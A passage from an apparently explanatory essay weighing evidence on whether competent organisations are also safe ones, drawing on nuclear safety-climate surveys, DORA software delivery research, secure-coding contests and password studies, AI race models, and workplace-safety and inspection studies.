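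The study's most direct evidence on competence and care comes from its questionnaire. Three statements covered training, such as whether it gave people the knowledge they needed to do their jobs. Four covered priorities, such as whether nuclear safety came before production goals. The two sets of ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.72. But the same people rated both, which tends to inflate correlations, and dividing by the average inflation for such ratings, 1.65, would reduce the figure to about 0.44. Good training is also only one part of competence.

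The two ratings differ more in how they correlate with plant records. Better training ratings went with fewer unplanned shutdowns in 2010 (−0.46) and less lost production in 2011 (−0.44), but had almost no link with shutdowns in 2011 (−0.09). The corresponding correlations for the priority of safety were all weaker than −0.25, though the one for 2011 shutdowns was slightly stronger than training's. Allegations to the regulator had almost no link with training. They correlated most strongly with a "questioning attitude", meaning that staff promptly identify and report conditions that could affect safety (−0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011). Training may therefore do more to keep a plant running, while a questioning attitude may do more to keep staff from taking their concerns to the regulator. This reading is tentative because the nine topics overlap heavily and the figures change considerably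 between years.

The cause of this link is also unclear. The 2010 figures cover the whole year, including the months before the survey, and workers at a plant that had just shut down twice may have rated it lower for that reason. The 2011 events can't have influenced answers from 2010, but a plant with problems in one year often has them in the next. The age of the equipment, a shortage of money or a recent sale to a private owner might affect both the answers and the shutdowns. Morrow and colleagues say that a single survey can't establish a cause.

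Pooled studies from other industries give limited evidence about the direction of causation. Clarke's 2006 analysis, summarised by Morrow and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.22 between safety climate and accidents in 25 studies of past accidents, and 0.35 in six studies that tracked later ones. If the link existed mainly because accidents worsen people's opinions of safety, the studies of past accidents should have found the stronger correlation. However, six studies is a small number, and individual studies that followed organisations over time have had mixed results. Zohar found that the safety climate of work groups in one manufacturing company predicted minor injuries over five months. Mearns and colleagues surveyed 13 offshore oil and gas installations and found links in the expected direction, but none were statistically significant and they were weaker in the second year.

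The nuclear figures may understate the link in less uniform industries. Every American plant has a licence from the same regulator and follows similar rules, so even the worst plant in the survey was probably well run by general industry standards. The effects of management are harder to detect when teams differ only slightly in how well they are managed. New companies with no common rules might differ far more.

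### Speed and stability in software teams

Software offers many more teams to compare. DORA, a research programme now part of Google Cloud, has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade about how their teams work and how well they deliver. Its results are the best-known evidence that teams that deliver quickly also tend to deliver reliably.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) measures speed, which it calls throughput, by how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often the team releases changes, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

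In the foreword, Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, recalls that many companies used to release software only once a year because each release involved hundreds of risky manual steps. The 2013 research suggested that reliability required much smaller and far more frequent releases. A small change is easier to test, and if it fails, the team knows where to look and can undo it. Automated tests improve both speed and stability because they save time and catch mistakes.

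DORA sorted the nearly 5,000 respondents to its 2025 survey into seven groups. The two best groups, each with 20% of respondents, did well on both speed and stability. Another 10% of respondents were in teams that struggled with both. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth".

Teams that do well at both show that a team can be fast and stable, and they suggest that good management helps. They don't show that a given team could release faster now without breaking more. Another 15% of respondents were in stable teams that worked at a slower, more deliberate pace, and 7% were in teams with effective people, successful products and very unstable software. The report describes this last group as slow in one place and as an example of "speed without stability" in another, so its speed is unclear.

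DORA has also tested Westrum's typology. It asks people how strongly they agree with six statements, for example that their team actively seeks information or that nobody punishes people who bring bad news, and averages the answers into one score. DORA reports that a generative culture predicts both software delivery performance (speed and stability combined) and the performance of the whole organisation. A shared cause should produce this pattern. But the same people rated both the culture and the results, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is.

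### What happens when only the speed improves

AI coding tools are close to a test of the mechanism, because they help a team write software faster but don't change how its managers treat bad news.

In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. In 2025 the association with throughput became positive, but greater use of AI was still associated with more instability. DORA also tested whether faster delivery made instability less harmful, perhaps by letting teams fix faults sooner, and found no sign that it did. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

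These estimates compare heavy AI users with otherwise similar people who use it less, rather than following teams before and after adoption. Still, they are consistent with the idea that speed and stability usually go together because the same management supports both. A tool that raises speed alone puts more changes through the same tests and reviews, which may not keep up. DORA offers a similar explanation, that AI amplifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones.

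DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) relies on the 2025 research for this point and predicts a temporary drop in productivity and stability at most organisations when they adopt AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that DORA's sample calculation assumes the share of failed releases rises from 5% to 6%, costing $344,000 in downtime. This increase is a budgeting assumption and shouldn't count as a new finding.

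More recent industry data suggest that teams can adapt. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analysed more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. The success rate for runs on the main version of teams' code had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were running more checks and repairing failures sooner. But most teams weren't delivering any faster, because they were starting more work than they could review and finish. *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that, with AI contributing to the increase, the company reviewed its quality and reliability controls and changed its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo faulty releases. In these cases, stability seems to have needed separate work after development sped up.

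Speed and quality also go together less consistently across industries than they do in DORA's best teams. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, reported in 2026 that financial services and traditional industries delivered software most slowly but rated the quality of their own software highest. These ratings are subjective, and the pattern may simply reflect stricter rules and older, more settled products, though a bank could still reasonably choose to deliver software slowly.

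### How far software stability stands in for safety

If a hospital's records system or an airline's booking system keeps failing, people can come to harm. The habits that keep software stable will therefore prevent some dangerous failures as well as ordinary ones.

But DORA's measures don't record how serious a failure is. A release that puts a button in the wrong place counts the same as one that exposes a million passwords, if both need immediate repair. A team could halve its failure rate by fixing trivial faults without fixing any dangerous ones.

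DORA's measures also count only failures that the team notices and wants to fix. Volkswagen's software for cheating on emissions tests did what the company intended, so its release could have counted as a complete success.

The link between speed and stability may depend on failures being minor and easy to reverse. A web company can release a change to a few users, watch for trouble and undo it within minutes, so frequent releases give it frequent practice. A reactor operator can't learn about meltdowns by trial and error, so it has to learn from lesser events such as vibrating pumps and unplanned shutdowns, which are useful only to the extent that they have the same causes as a meltdown.

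## Making a system work and making it safe as different skills

Good management brings problems to people who can fix them, but somebody has to recognise the problem first. Ordinary testing helps only partly, because it checks whether a system does what its designers intended and so misses the situations nobody thought of, which cause many accidents. A team may therefore be excellent at making things work, and pass many tests, but still be poor at foreseeing harm.

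### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a system can be reliable or safe without being both. A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it doesn't cause accidents.

Leveson gives the example of a chemical reactor whose computer controlled the supply of catalyst and the flow of cooling water. The programmers were told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its controls as they were. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when the computer had just added catalyst and had only just begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left its controls alone, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated,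 and a relief valve released the reactor's contents into the air.

The sensor, the computer and the valve all worked as designed, so more reliable parts wouldn't have prevented the accident. The fault was in the rule about alarms, which sounds cautious and would have been harmless at most other times. To find it, someone had to ask what would happen if an alarm came just as the reactor needed more cooling. Asking this takes some knowledge of both the chemistry and the software, and on a large project that knowledge may be split between different people.

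Making a system safer can also make it less reliable. If the Washington transit authority had slowed its trains over the faulty track circuit, passengers would have been safer, but the trains would have run late.

Unplanned shutdowns and the failed releases that DORA counts are therefore only partial evidence about safety. Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety shows that a reliable system may be dangerous, but not how often teams that build reliable systems build dangerous ones.

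### The security mindset

Computer security specialists call the habit of looking for this kind of trouble "the security mindset". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described it in a 2008 essay of that title, in which he remembers opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained no ants, only a card to send to the manufacturer with an address where it could post some. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he put on the card.

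Schneier thinks the security mindset doesn't come naturally to engineers, who spend their time thinking about how to make things work. He also suspects that teaching someone cryptography is much easier than teaching them this mindset.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) divides the skill of making a system safe into two levels. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time. A programmer who worries that thieves will copy a website's password file might restrict access to the file. The deeper skill is to design the system so that its safety depends on as few assumptions as possible. For instance, the website can store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the website hashes what the user typed and compares the two hashes. A thief who copies the file then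 gets much less out of it, even after getting in by a route that nobody had imagined.

Yudkowsky considers the deeper skill rare and hard to teach. If he is right, a company could hire the best engineers and still have almost nobody who can see how its product might cause a disaster.

The skill may not require a rare gift, though. Schneier's essay itself discusses a University of Washington course in which students practised the mindset by writing security reviews of everyday products. Chemical engineers have turned part of the skill into a procedure, the hazard and operability study, which the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. A group goes through the plans of a plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen with more flow than intended, less flow, no flow or flow in the wrong direction. Asking about "less flow" in the cooling pipe at each stage of the reaction might well have exposed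 the fault in Leveson's reactor. The group needs patience and a good knowledge of the plant, but its members don't need exceptional talent. The procedure probably works less well on a new kind of plant, because the group doesn't yet know which questions to ask.

Accidents also differ from attacks because no one is searching for the system's weakest point or choosing the worst moment for it to fail. Security therefore requires more foresight than much of ordinary safety engineering, and evidence about security may make accidents seem harder to prevent than they are.

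### The Build It, Break It, Fix It contests

Schneier and Yudkowsky argue mostly from examples. A set of programming contests gives more systematic evidence, because the organisers measured both how well teams built software and how secure it was. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) analyses three contests from 2015 and 2016 with 156 teams. Most contestants had just finished a series of online courses covering secure software and cryptography, and they had about ten years of programming experience on average.

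In the first phase, each team had about two weeks to write a program in any language. In one contest, teams had to log people's movements around an art gallery without letting outsiders read or alter the log. In another, they had to build a cash machine and a bank that could communicate safely while an attacker intercepted their messages. In the third, they had to build a shared database whose users could control who could see or change their data.

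A team's "ship score" measured the quality of its program before anyone attacked it. The program earned 50 points for each compulsory test of correct behaviour and 25 for each optional one. It also earned up to 50 points on each performance test, depending on where it came between the worst and best entries:

points = 50 × (worst − own) ÷ (worst − best)

If the slowest program took 10 seconds, the fastest took 2 and a team's took 4, the team got 50 × 6 ÷ 8 = 37.5 points.

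In the second phase, teams studied one another's code and submitted test cases to prove they had found a fault. The builders lost 25 points for an ordinary bug, 50 for a crash that involved unsafe use of memory, and 100 for a security failure. The finders gained the same number of points, but shared them if several teams found the same fault.

In the third phase, builders could repair their programs. If one repair fixed several reported faults, the builders lost points for only one. Many teams made no repairs, and the repairs covered only 23 to 45 percent of the valid reports, depending on the contest. Parker and colleagues therefore distrusted points lost as a measure of quality and looked at whether anyone had found at least one security flaw in a program.

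The table shows which traits went with each result, after allowing for differences between the contests. The right-hand column lists links that narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Result | Clear link | Possible link |
|---|---|---|
| Higher ship score | Writing in C or C++ (113 to 133 points more than other languages) | Knowing more programming languages (6 points each) |
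| No security flaw found | Writing in a language such as Java or Go instead of C or C++ | Larger team; more members who knew C |
| Higher score for finding faults | Larger team (387 points per member) | More programming experience (88 points per year) |
| More security flaws found in other programs | Larger team (1.2 flaws per member); having built a qualifying program (4 flaws) | |

C and C++ give programmers direct control over the computer's memory, which makes programs fast, and speed accounted for most of the higher ship scores. But that control also allows memory errors that languages such as Java prevent. Attackers found security flaws in 17 of the 21 programs written in C or C++ (81%). Parker and colleagues estimate that the odds of a flaw were about 11 times lower for languages like Java and Go, which implies that roughly 28% of comparable programs would have had one. The estimate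 is imprecise, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 50.

Parker and colleagues don't report how ship scores correlated with security flaws, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The choice of language associated with the highest ship scores was also associated with more security flaws. This may reflect the language more than the programmers, since the same people might have written a slower and safer program in Java. But teams that had built a qualifying program found about four more security flaws in other teams' work than teams that hadn't (the range for this estimate runs from almost no extra flaws to eight). Perhaps better programmers are better at seeing how software can fail, or perhaps these teams had just solved the same problem and knew where it was difficult.

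Programs that failed the compulsory tests never reached the second phase, so nobody attacked them. The contests therefore can't show whether the worst builders' code was also the least secure.

### Slips and misunderstandings

A programmer can leave a security flaw in a program by implementing the right protection incorrectly, or by not understanding what protection the program needs. Careful work and testing should catch many errors of the first kind. The second kind is closer to what Schneier and Yudkowsky had in mind.

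To find out which was more common, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues examined 94 programs from the same series of contests, including an earlier contest from 2014, in *Understanding security mistakes developers make* (2020). Rival teams had submitted 866 successful exploits against these programs. After grouping exploits that used the same flaw and adding flaws they found themselves, the researchers had 182 separate flaws. Two researchers spent about six months classifying them.

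In one example of a slip, a team writing a cash-machine program gave each message a one-time number so that the bank could refuse any message an attacker had copied and resent. The program checked each number against a list of used numbers, but the team forgot to add the numbers to the list, so an attacker could resend any message.

One of the gallery programs worked as its team intended, but it had a flaw because the team misunderstood how to secure the log. The team put a cryptographic seal on each log entry, so nobody could change an entry without detection. But nothing sealed the log as a whole, so an attacker could still delete, repeat or reorder entries.

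Only 21% of programs had a slip, while 78% had at least one flaw that came from a lack of understanding. Half of the programs lacked a necessary protection, and 56% had a protection that the team had misunderstood. Only 6% of the teams that needed encryption left it out, but 45% of all teams missed a less obvious requirement, such as detecting tampering. One gallery team switched off the tamper protection that its software library provided automatically, noting that this would improve performance.

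The slips were also easier for rival teams to find. They exploited 97% of the slips, compared with 71% of the flaws of understanding. So a company that invites outsiders to attack its product may remove nearly all its slips and still have some flaws of understanding.

General engineering skill did help with slips. Teams that kept their security code in one place made about 64% fewer slips than teams that scattered it through the program. One database team had written its access checks four times and, when it found an error, corrected only one copy, a mistake that a tidy programmer is less likely to make.

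Votipka and colleagues found that neither programming experience nor security training significantly affected any type of flaw, and concluded that any effect was probably small. The online course had covered every protection needed in the contests, yet 55% of the teams that took it missed a less obvious one.

Votipka and colleagues suggest that years of programming are the wrong kind of experience, a more ordinary explanation for this than a rare gift. Votipka had earlier compared expert hackers with software testers and concluded that they differed mainly in the variety of security flaws they had seen. If so, engineers can learn to foresee harm, but not necessarily by building things that work.

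Engineers can also rely on other people's foresight. Parker and colleagues describe a cash-machine team that used a well-designed cryptographic library, so attackers would have had to break the library first. Few such libraries existed for the database problem. Most teams wrote their own access checks, and the odds of a security flaw were about 32 times as high as in the gallery contest. Part of that gap arose because the database contest's rules made attacks easier to reuse. Still, relying on others' foresight is likely to help least with new technology, because nobody has yet had time to learn how it fails.

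### Programmers who weren't asked for security

The contestants knew that rivals would attack their code, but in ordinary work a programmer may have to realise without being told that security matters.

For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students a day in a laboratory to write the registration system for a university social network. They told ten to store the passwords securely. They told the other ten that the study was about the usability of programming tools and didn't mention security.

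None of the ten students without the instruction protected the passwords. Of the ten with it, seven at least hashed them, and four met the researchers' standard for good industry practice.

Fifteen of the 20 programs worked, but nine of those left the passwords completely unprotected. Knowledge didn't guarantee security either. Half the students used a programming framework with a ready-made tool for secure storage. All five uninstructed students in that group could explain hashing well, but none of them used the tool. One instructed student, who had the lowest self-rated security knowledge of anyone and couldn't explain hashing correctly, used the tool. That student's program met the security standard but didn't work.

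Several students said they hadn't thought of the task as a security problem, or that security wasn't in the requirements. Some expected that in a real company a supervisor or a security expert would check. The instruction changed what most of the students did, which suggests that many of them lacked a prompt more than they lacked ability. But password hashing is a standard solution to a well-known problem, and nobody can give such an instruction about a danger that no one in the organisation has recognised.

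Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) found much the same result when they extended the experiment to 40 students in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*. Of the 20 students who had the instruction, 14 tried to store the passwords securely. Two of the 20 who didn't have it tried, and both gave up. Many students said they would have done better for a real employer.

To test that excuse, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had just lost its programmer. They hired 43 freelancers online and accepted only working code. One freelancer suspected a study, so the researchers left them out of the comparison. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers told to store passwords securely did so, compared with four of the 21 who hadn't been told. Any kind of hashing counted as secure, even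 methods that experts consider obsolete.

When freelancers submitted an unprotected password file, the researchers asked them to store the passwords securely. Half of those asked responded within about three hours. One called the request "a piece of cake" and took ten minutes, but used an obsolete method. Another asked for an extra €20. Eight of the 43 freelancers used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and one of them described the result as "very tough to decrypt". *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) also found that developers who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice.

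The freelancers' experience with the programming language made no clear difference to security, but the sample was too small to detect anything except a large effect. A bigger study of 307 programmers by Acar and colleagues, summarised by Naiakshina and colleagues, found that programmers with more experience of the language they used wrote more functional and more secure code. In a later version of the password experiment, 36 company developers also did better than the students, though they too did better when someone asked for security. General skill therefore probably helps to some extent, but it is a poor substitute for asking developers for security.

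### Racing drivers on ordinary roads

A skilled team may also foresee a danger but accept it, trusting its own skill to avoid trouble. The best-known evidence comes from driving. In 1974, Allan Williams and Brian O'Neill of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared the road records of licensed racing drivers in Florida, New York and Texas with those of other drivers of the same sex and similar age. The racing drivers were almost certainly no worse at controlling a car, but they had more crashes and speeding offences on ordinary roads.

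The study shows that skill at handling a car doesn't guarantee a safe record, because the driver also chooses how fast to go. Engineers make a similar choice when they decide how close to its limits to run a machine. The study doesn't show that skill makes people dangerous. People who love speed are more likely to take up racing, and they might have had even more crashes without the training. Some of the difference may also come from how much the racing drivers drove, and in what cars.

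### Competence and concern about AI

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether someone who dismisses the danger is likely to be less competent in general. In one online exchange about AI strategy, a writer argued that the risks will become more obvious as AI improves, so whether decision-makers are worried now matters less than whether they are broadly competent and can respond sensibly under stress.

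A commenter agreed that this was a good point but thought that people who don't take AI risk seriously are already somewhat likely to lack important forms of competence. The commenter thought this inference was stronger than it had been four years earlier and applied more to AI scientists than to policy staff in Washington, who have had less contact with the technology.

The response was that people who do take the risk seriously tend to lack the ability to work well in complicated, fast-moving situations. On this view, some people prefer to think first and are good at taking abstract ideas seriously, while others prefer to act first and are good at getting things done. Most people lean one way, though they can learn to do both.

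Neither side offered data. The commenter's inference depends on the danger being real, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that. The supposed trade-off between thinkers and doers could also be a selection effect, if people become prominent in AI by being very good at either thinking or doing.

If the trade-off is real, however, a company would need both kinds of people, and the worried ones would need enough influence to affect what the others build. Concern alone wouldn't be enough. Naiakshina and colleagues told 21 freelancers from the start to store passwords securely, and eight of them still submitted code that stored passwords insecurely.

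## When safety costs time or money

A team that foresees a danger still has to spend time or money to avoid it, and its rivals may decide not to. If two teams are equally skilled and one spends three extra months on tests, the other can reach the market three months earlier, and may then have more customers, more money and better recruits for its next product. So competition could stop skill and care from going together, even in an industry where good management promotes both. People often cite this pressure to explain why AI companies have weakened their safety pledges.

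The strength of this effect depends on how much the team itself suffers from carelessness. A shortcut saves little if it soon leads to breakdowns, but it can be a real advantage if the trouble comes years later or never.

### A race decided by skill minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

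The maximum, μ, represents how much skill matters compared with shortcuts. If μ is 10, a brilliant team can take every precaution and still beat a mediocre team that takes none. If μ is 0.1, no team can be more than 0.1 ahead in skill, so any team can overtake another with a small cut in safety.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

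Suppose every team knows how skilled the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ (delta). To win, the runner-up has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to cut its safety as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

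The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ ÷ *e*, up to the maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, that is 0.6. The runner-up could win only by dropping its safety to 0.3, and it already expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from losing, so it would gain nothing. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can take every precaution, but with a lead of 0.05, its safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

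Only the lead matters here. Two brilliant teams running neck and neck are more dangerous than one decent team far ahead of poor ones.

The result changes if each team knows only its own capability. A small cut in safety then makes a team more likely to beat an unknown rival, but it also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. A highly skilled team probably would have won anyway, so it has more to lose from the cut. At equilibrium, with *n* teams, each team's safety is

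*s* = *c* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1

Below that maximum, safety rises in direct proportion to skill. The most skilled team always wins, and no other team is safer. The model produces the ranking that optimists such as Pinker and LeCun would expect, even though every precaution in it slows a team down.

If none of the *n* teams knows even its own capability, they all choose the same safety level *s*, so skill and safety are uncorrelated. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε in the 1 ÷ *n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ ÷ (*en*).

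This table gives the chance that the race ends in disaster when enmity is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Disaster becomes less likely as skill matters more (a higher μ). Extra knowledge never lowers the risk in these examples, though with five teams and μ at 1 it raises the risk only from 80% to 83%. When teams know only their own skill, a close race between two strong teams is fairly safe, because neither knows that the other is close. If they can see each other's skill, both feel pressure to cut back on safety.

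The third row matters most for the argument about reckless companies. When each of five teams knows only its own skill, the correlation between skill and safety is 1, so the most skilled team is also the safest. That team wins, yet the race still ends in disaster 83% of the time. Even a team with the highest possible skill chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

Teams in this model freely choose how safe to be, whereas the earlier selection calculation treated safety as a fixed habit. Real safety cultures are probably somewhere in between, since a company can cancel a test in an afternoon but may need years to rebuild the habit of testing. Every team in the model also has the same attitude to risk and an accurate idea of the danger. A real leading team might be reckless or not believe in the danger, and so use none of its lead for safety, even when the lead is large enough to allow it.

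The assumption that precautions only ever slow a team down is also open to question, because automated tests can make software teams both faster and more stable. So is the assumption, noted in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. If a disaster mainly hurt the team that caused it, rivals would have less reason to take the risk themselves.

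Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, leave out differences in skill and ask which habits spread as teams copy successful rivals. In one case, the prize is near and teams that ignore safety work 1.5 times as fast. All the teams would be better off being safe if ignoring safety led to disaster more than 33% of the time, but safe habits win out only above 78%. At 75%, about 81% of teams end up ignoring safety. When the prize is very distant, steady earnings along the way matter more, and the unsafe share falls to between 13% and 20% in two examples with the same disaster risk.

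### When more resources make a race safer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

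The expected value of reaching AGI also depends on the number of companies. It is positive for a company below a critical number and negative above it, yet the companies race even when it is negative.

A made-up example shows how it can be rational to build AGI despite expecting a loss. Suppose the first company to build it has a 60% chance of a prize worth 100 and a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which everyone loses 200. Building it first is worth 60 − 80 = −20 on average, so a company with no rivals would stay out. But if a rival is going to build AGI with the same risk, staying out is worth −80, so the company would rather build it first.

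*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar result from a separate model the "suicide region." It also argues that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment.

Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom when the number of companies is below the critical number and raises it when the number is above. Perhaps this is because companies that expect to gain from AGI have more to protect than companies that race only because others do.

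A better-equipped industry is therefore not necessarily a safer one. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is well ahead can take care and still win, but improving every team equally puts none of them ahead. In both models, risk is generally lower with fewer competitors. But in the older one, adding teams can lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is then less likely to be unskilled.

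In the model described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too. A careful company that slows down would then not simply lose to a reckless one. This depends on the rivals believing the commitment and understanding the danger roughly as the companies in the model do.

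### Do safe employers go out of business?

These results come from models and depend on the models' assumptions. The largest study of what happens to real organisations, *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020), looked at worker safety among ordinary employers. It followed more than 100,000 organisations in the US state of Oregon from 1989 to 2014, and counted an organisation as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner.

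The researchers measured safety by insurance claims known as "disabling claims", which cover injuries that keep a worker off the job for at least three days or are likely to cause permanent disability. Employers find serious injuries harder to hide than minor ones, so under-reporting should affect this measure less.

Most of the research team expected safer organisations to last longer, but organisations with claims outlasted those without, by 56 percent at most, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. UCD, the lead researcher's university, expressed the result differently in its headline, *Study warns that companies providing safe workplaces are 20% more likely to* go under (2020).

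The pattern was strongest among larger, older companies, which are also best able to pay for safety. Among companies with more than 100 employees, those with claims were more likely to survive unless their claims exceeded about $9 million a quarter, which almost never happens. Companies with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims. For young, small or fast-growing companies, expensive claims were more likely to threaten survival.

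One of the researchers, Anthony Veltri, offers an explanation in *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business will Fail*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. An employer that reduces slack gets more work out of the same staff and avoids the cost of safety measures, but makes accidents more likely. The data couldn't confirm this because they don't record why companies with claims lasted longer.

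Injury claims may also reflect how much work a company has, rather than how careless it is. A busy warehouse whose staff work long hours will have more injuries and is also unlikely to go bankrupt, while a failing one may have no injuries because it has no work. Pagell and colleagues controlled for growth, output per worker and industry, but they sometimes had to use proxies, so some of this bias may remain. Injured workers also don't always file claims. If workers at struggling companies file fewer because they are more afraid of losing their jobs, those companies will look safer than they are.

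Chance also affects injury records. Suppose each worker has a 1% chance of a disabling injury every year at a careful company and a 2% chance at a careless one. With ten employees, the careful company has about a 10% chance of a claim in a given year and the careless one about 18%, so most careless companies would have no claims that year and would look safe. Random error like this usually hides a link rather than creating one, so it might help explain why the researchers found so little effect among small companies.

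By contrast, supplementary results in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* (2025) suggest that injuries harm a company's performance. Survival is also not the same as engineering competence. The Oregon study is good evidence that markets don't reliably drive employers with poor worker safety out of business, but much weaker evidence that poor safety helps them.

### What happened when inspectors called

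To find out whether safety itself hurts a company, someone has to make some companies safer and leave similar ones alone. California's workplace safety agency came close to doing this between 1996 and 2006, when it randomly chose companies in dangerous industries for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used these inspections as an experiment. Levine described it to Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012).

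They compared 409 inspected companies with 409 others from the same industries and regions, matched as closely as possible by number of employees. They used injury data from insurance records rather than the companies' own logs, because inspectors often demand better record-keeping, which can make injuries appear to rise.

Inspected companies had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, which was as long as the researchers looked. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The effects on the size of the business were small and uncertain:

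| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

"No detectable job loss" is a fair description, since any fall in employment was probably tiny. The sales figures are less reassuring because they are compatible with a fall of 8%. Roughly 18 inspected companies closed, compared with roughly 23 in the control group. With so few closures, inspections could have raised the closure rate by almost 2 percentage points or lowered it by about 4.

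A larger trial of federal inspections covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that inspected workplaces had 4% fewer serious injuries over about four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. It reports no significant change in any business outcome. Many workplaces in the comparison group were inspected later, which would make the effect look smaller. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated a 9% reduction over five years.

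The INFORMS press release contradicts part of this by describing the effects of inspections as short-lived, but the random trials are better evidence of how long those effects last.

The California and Oregon results may both be right. An inspector probably finds the cheap improvements first, such as a missing guard on a saw, and these may cost less than the injuries they prevent. Getting from few injuries to none could be much more expensive. If so, a badly run company can become safer without losing anything, but a careful one has to give something up.

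### Nuclear plants under new owners

Competition can even reward safety. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold or transferred about half the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete on the electricity market. Before that, regulators had set prices so that utilities could recover their costs. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved while output rose, although some people had feared the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

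An earlier version, Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, gives detailed results for 103 reactors. Hausman compared changes at the transferred reactors with changes over the same years at reactors that stayed with their utilities. This removes the effects of industry-wide trends and of permanent differences between reactors.

| Measure | Change after the transfer | Change for the same output |
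|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |

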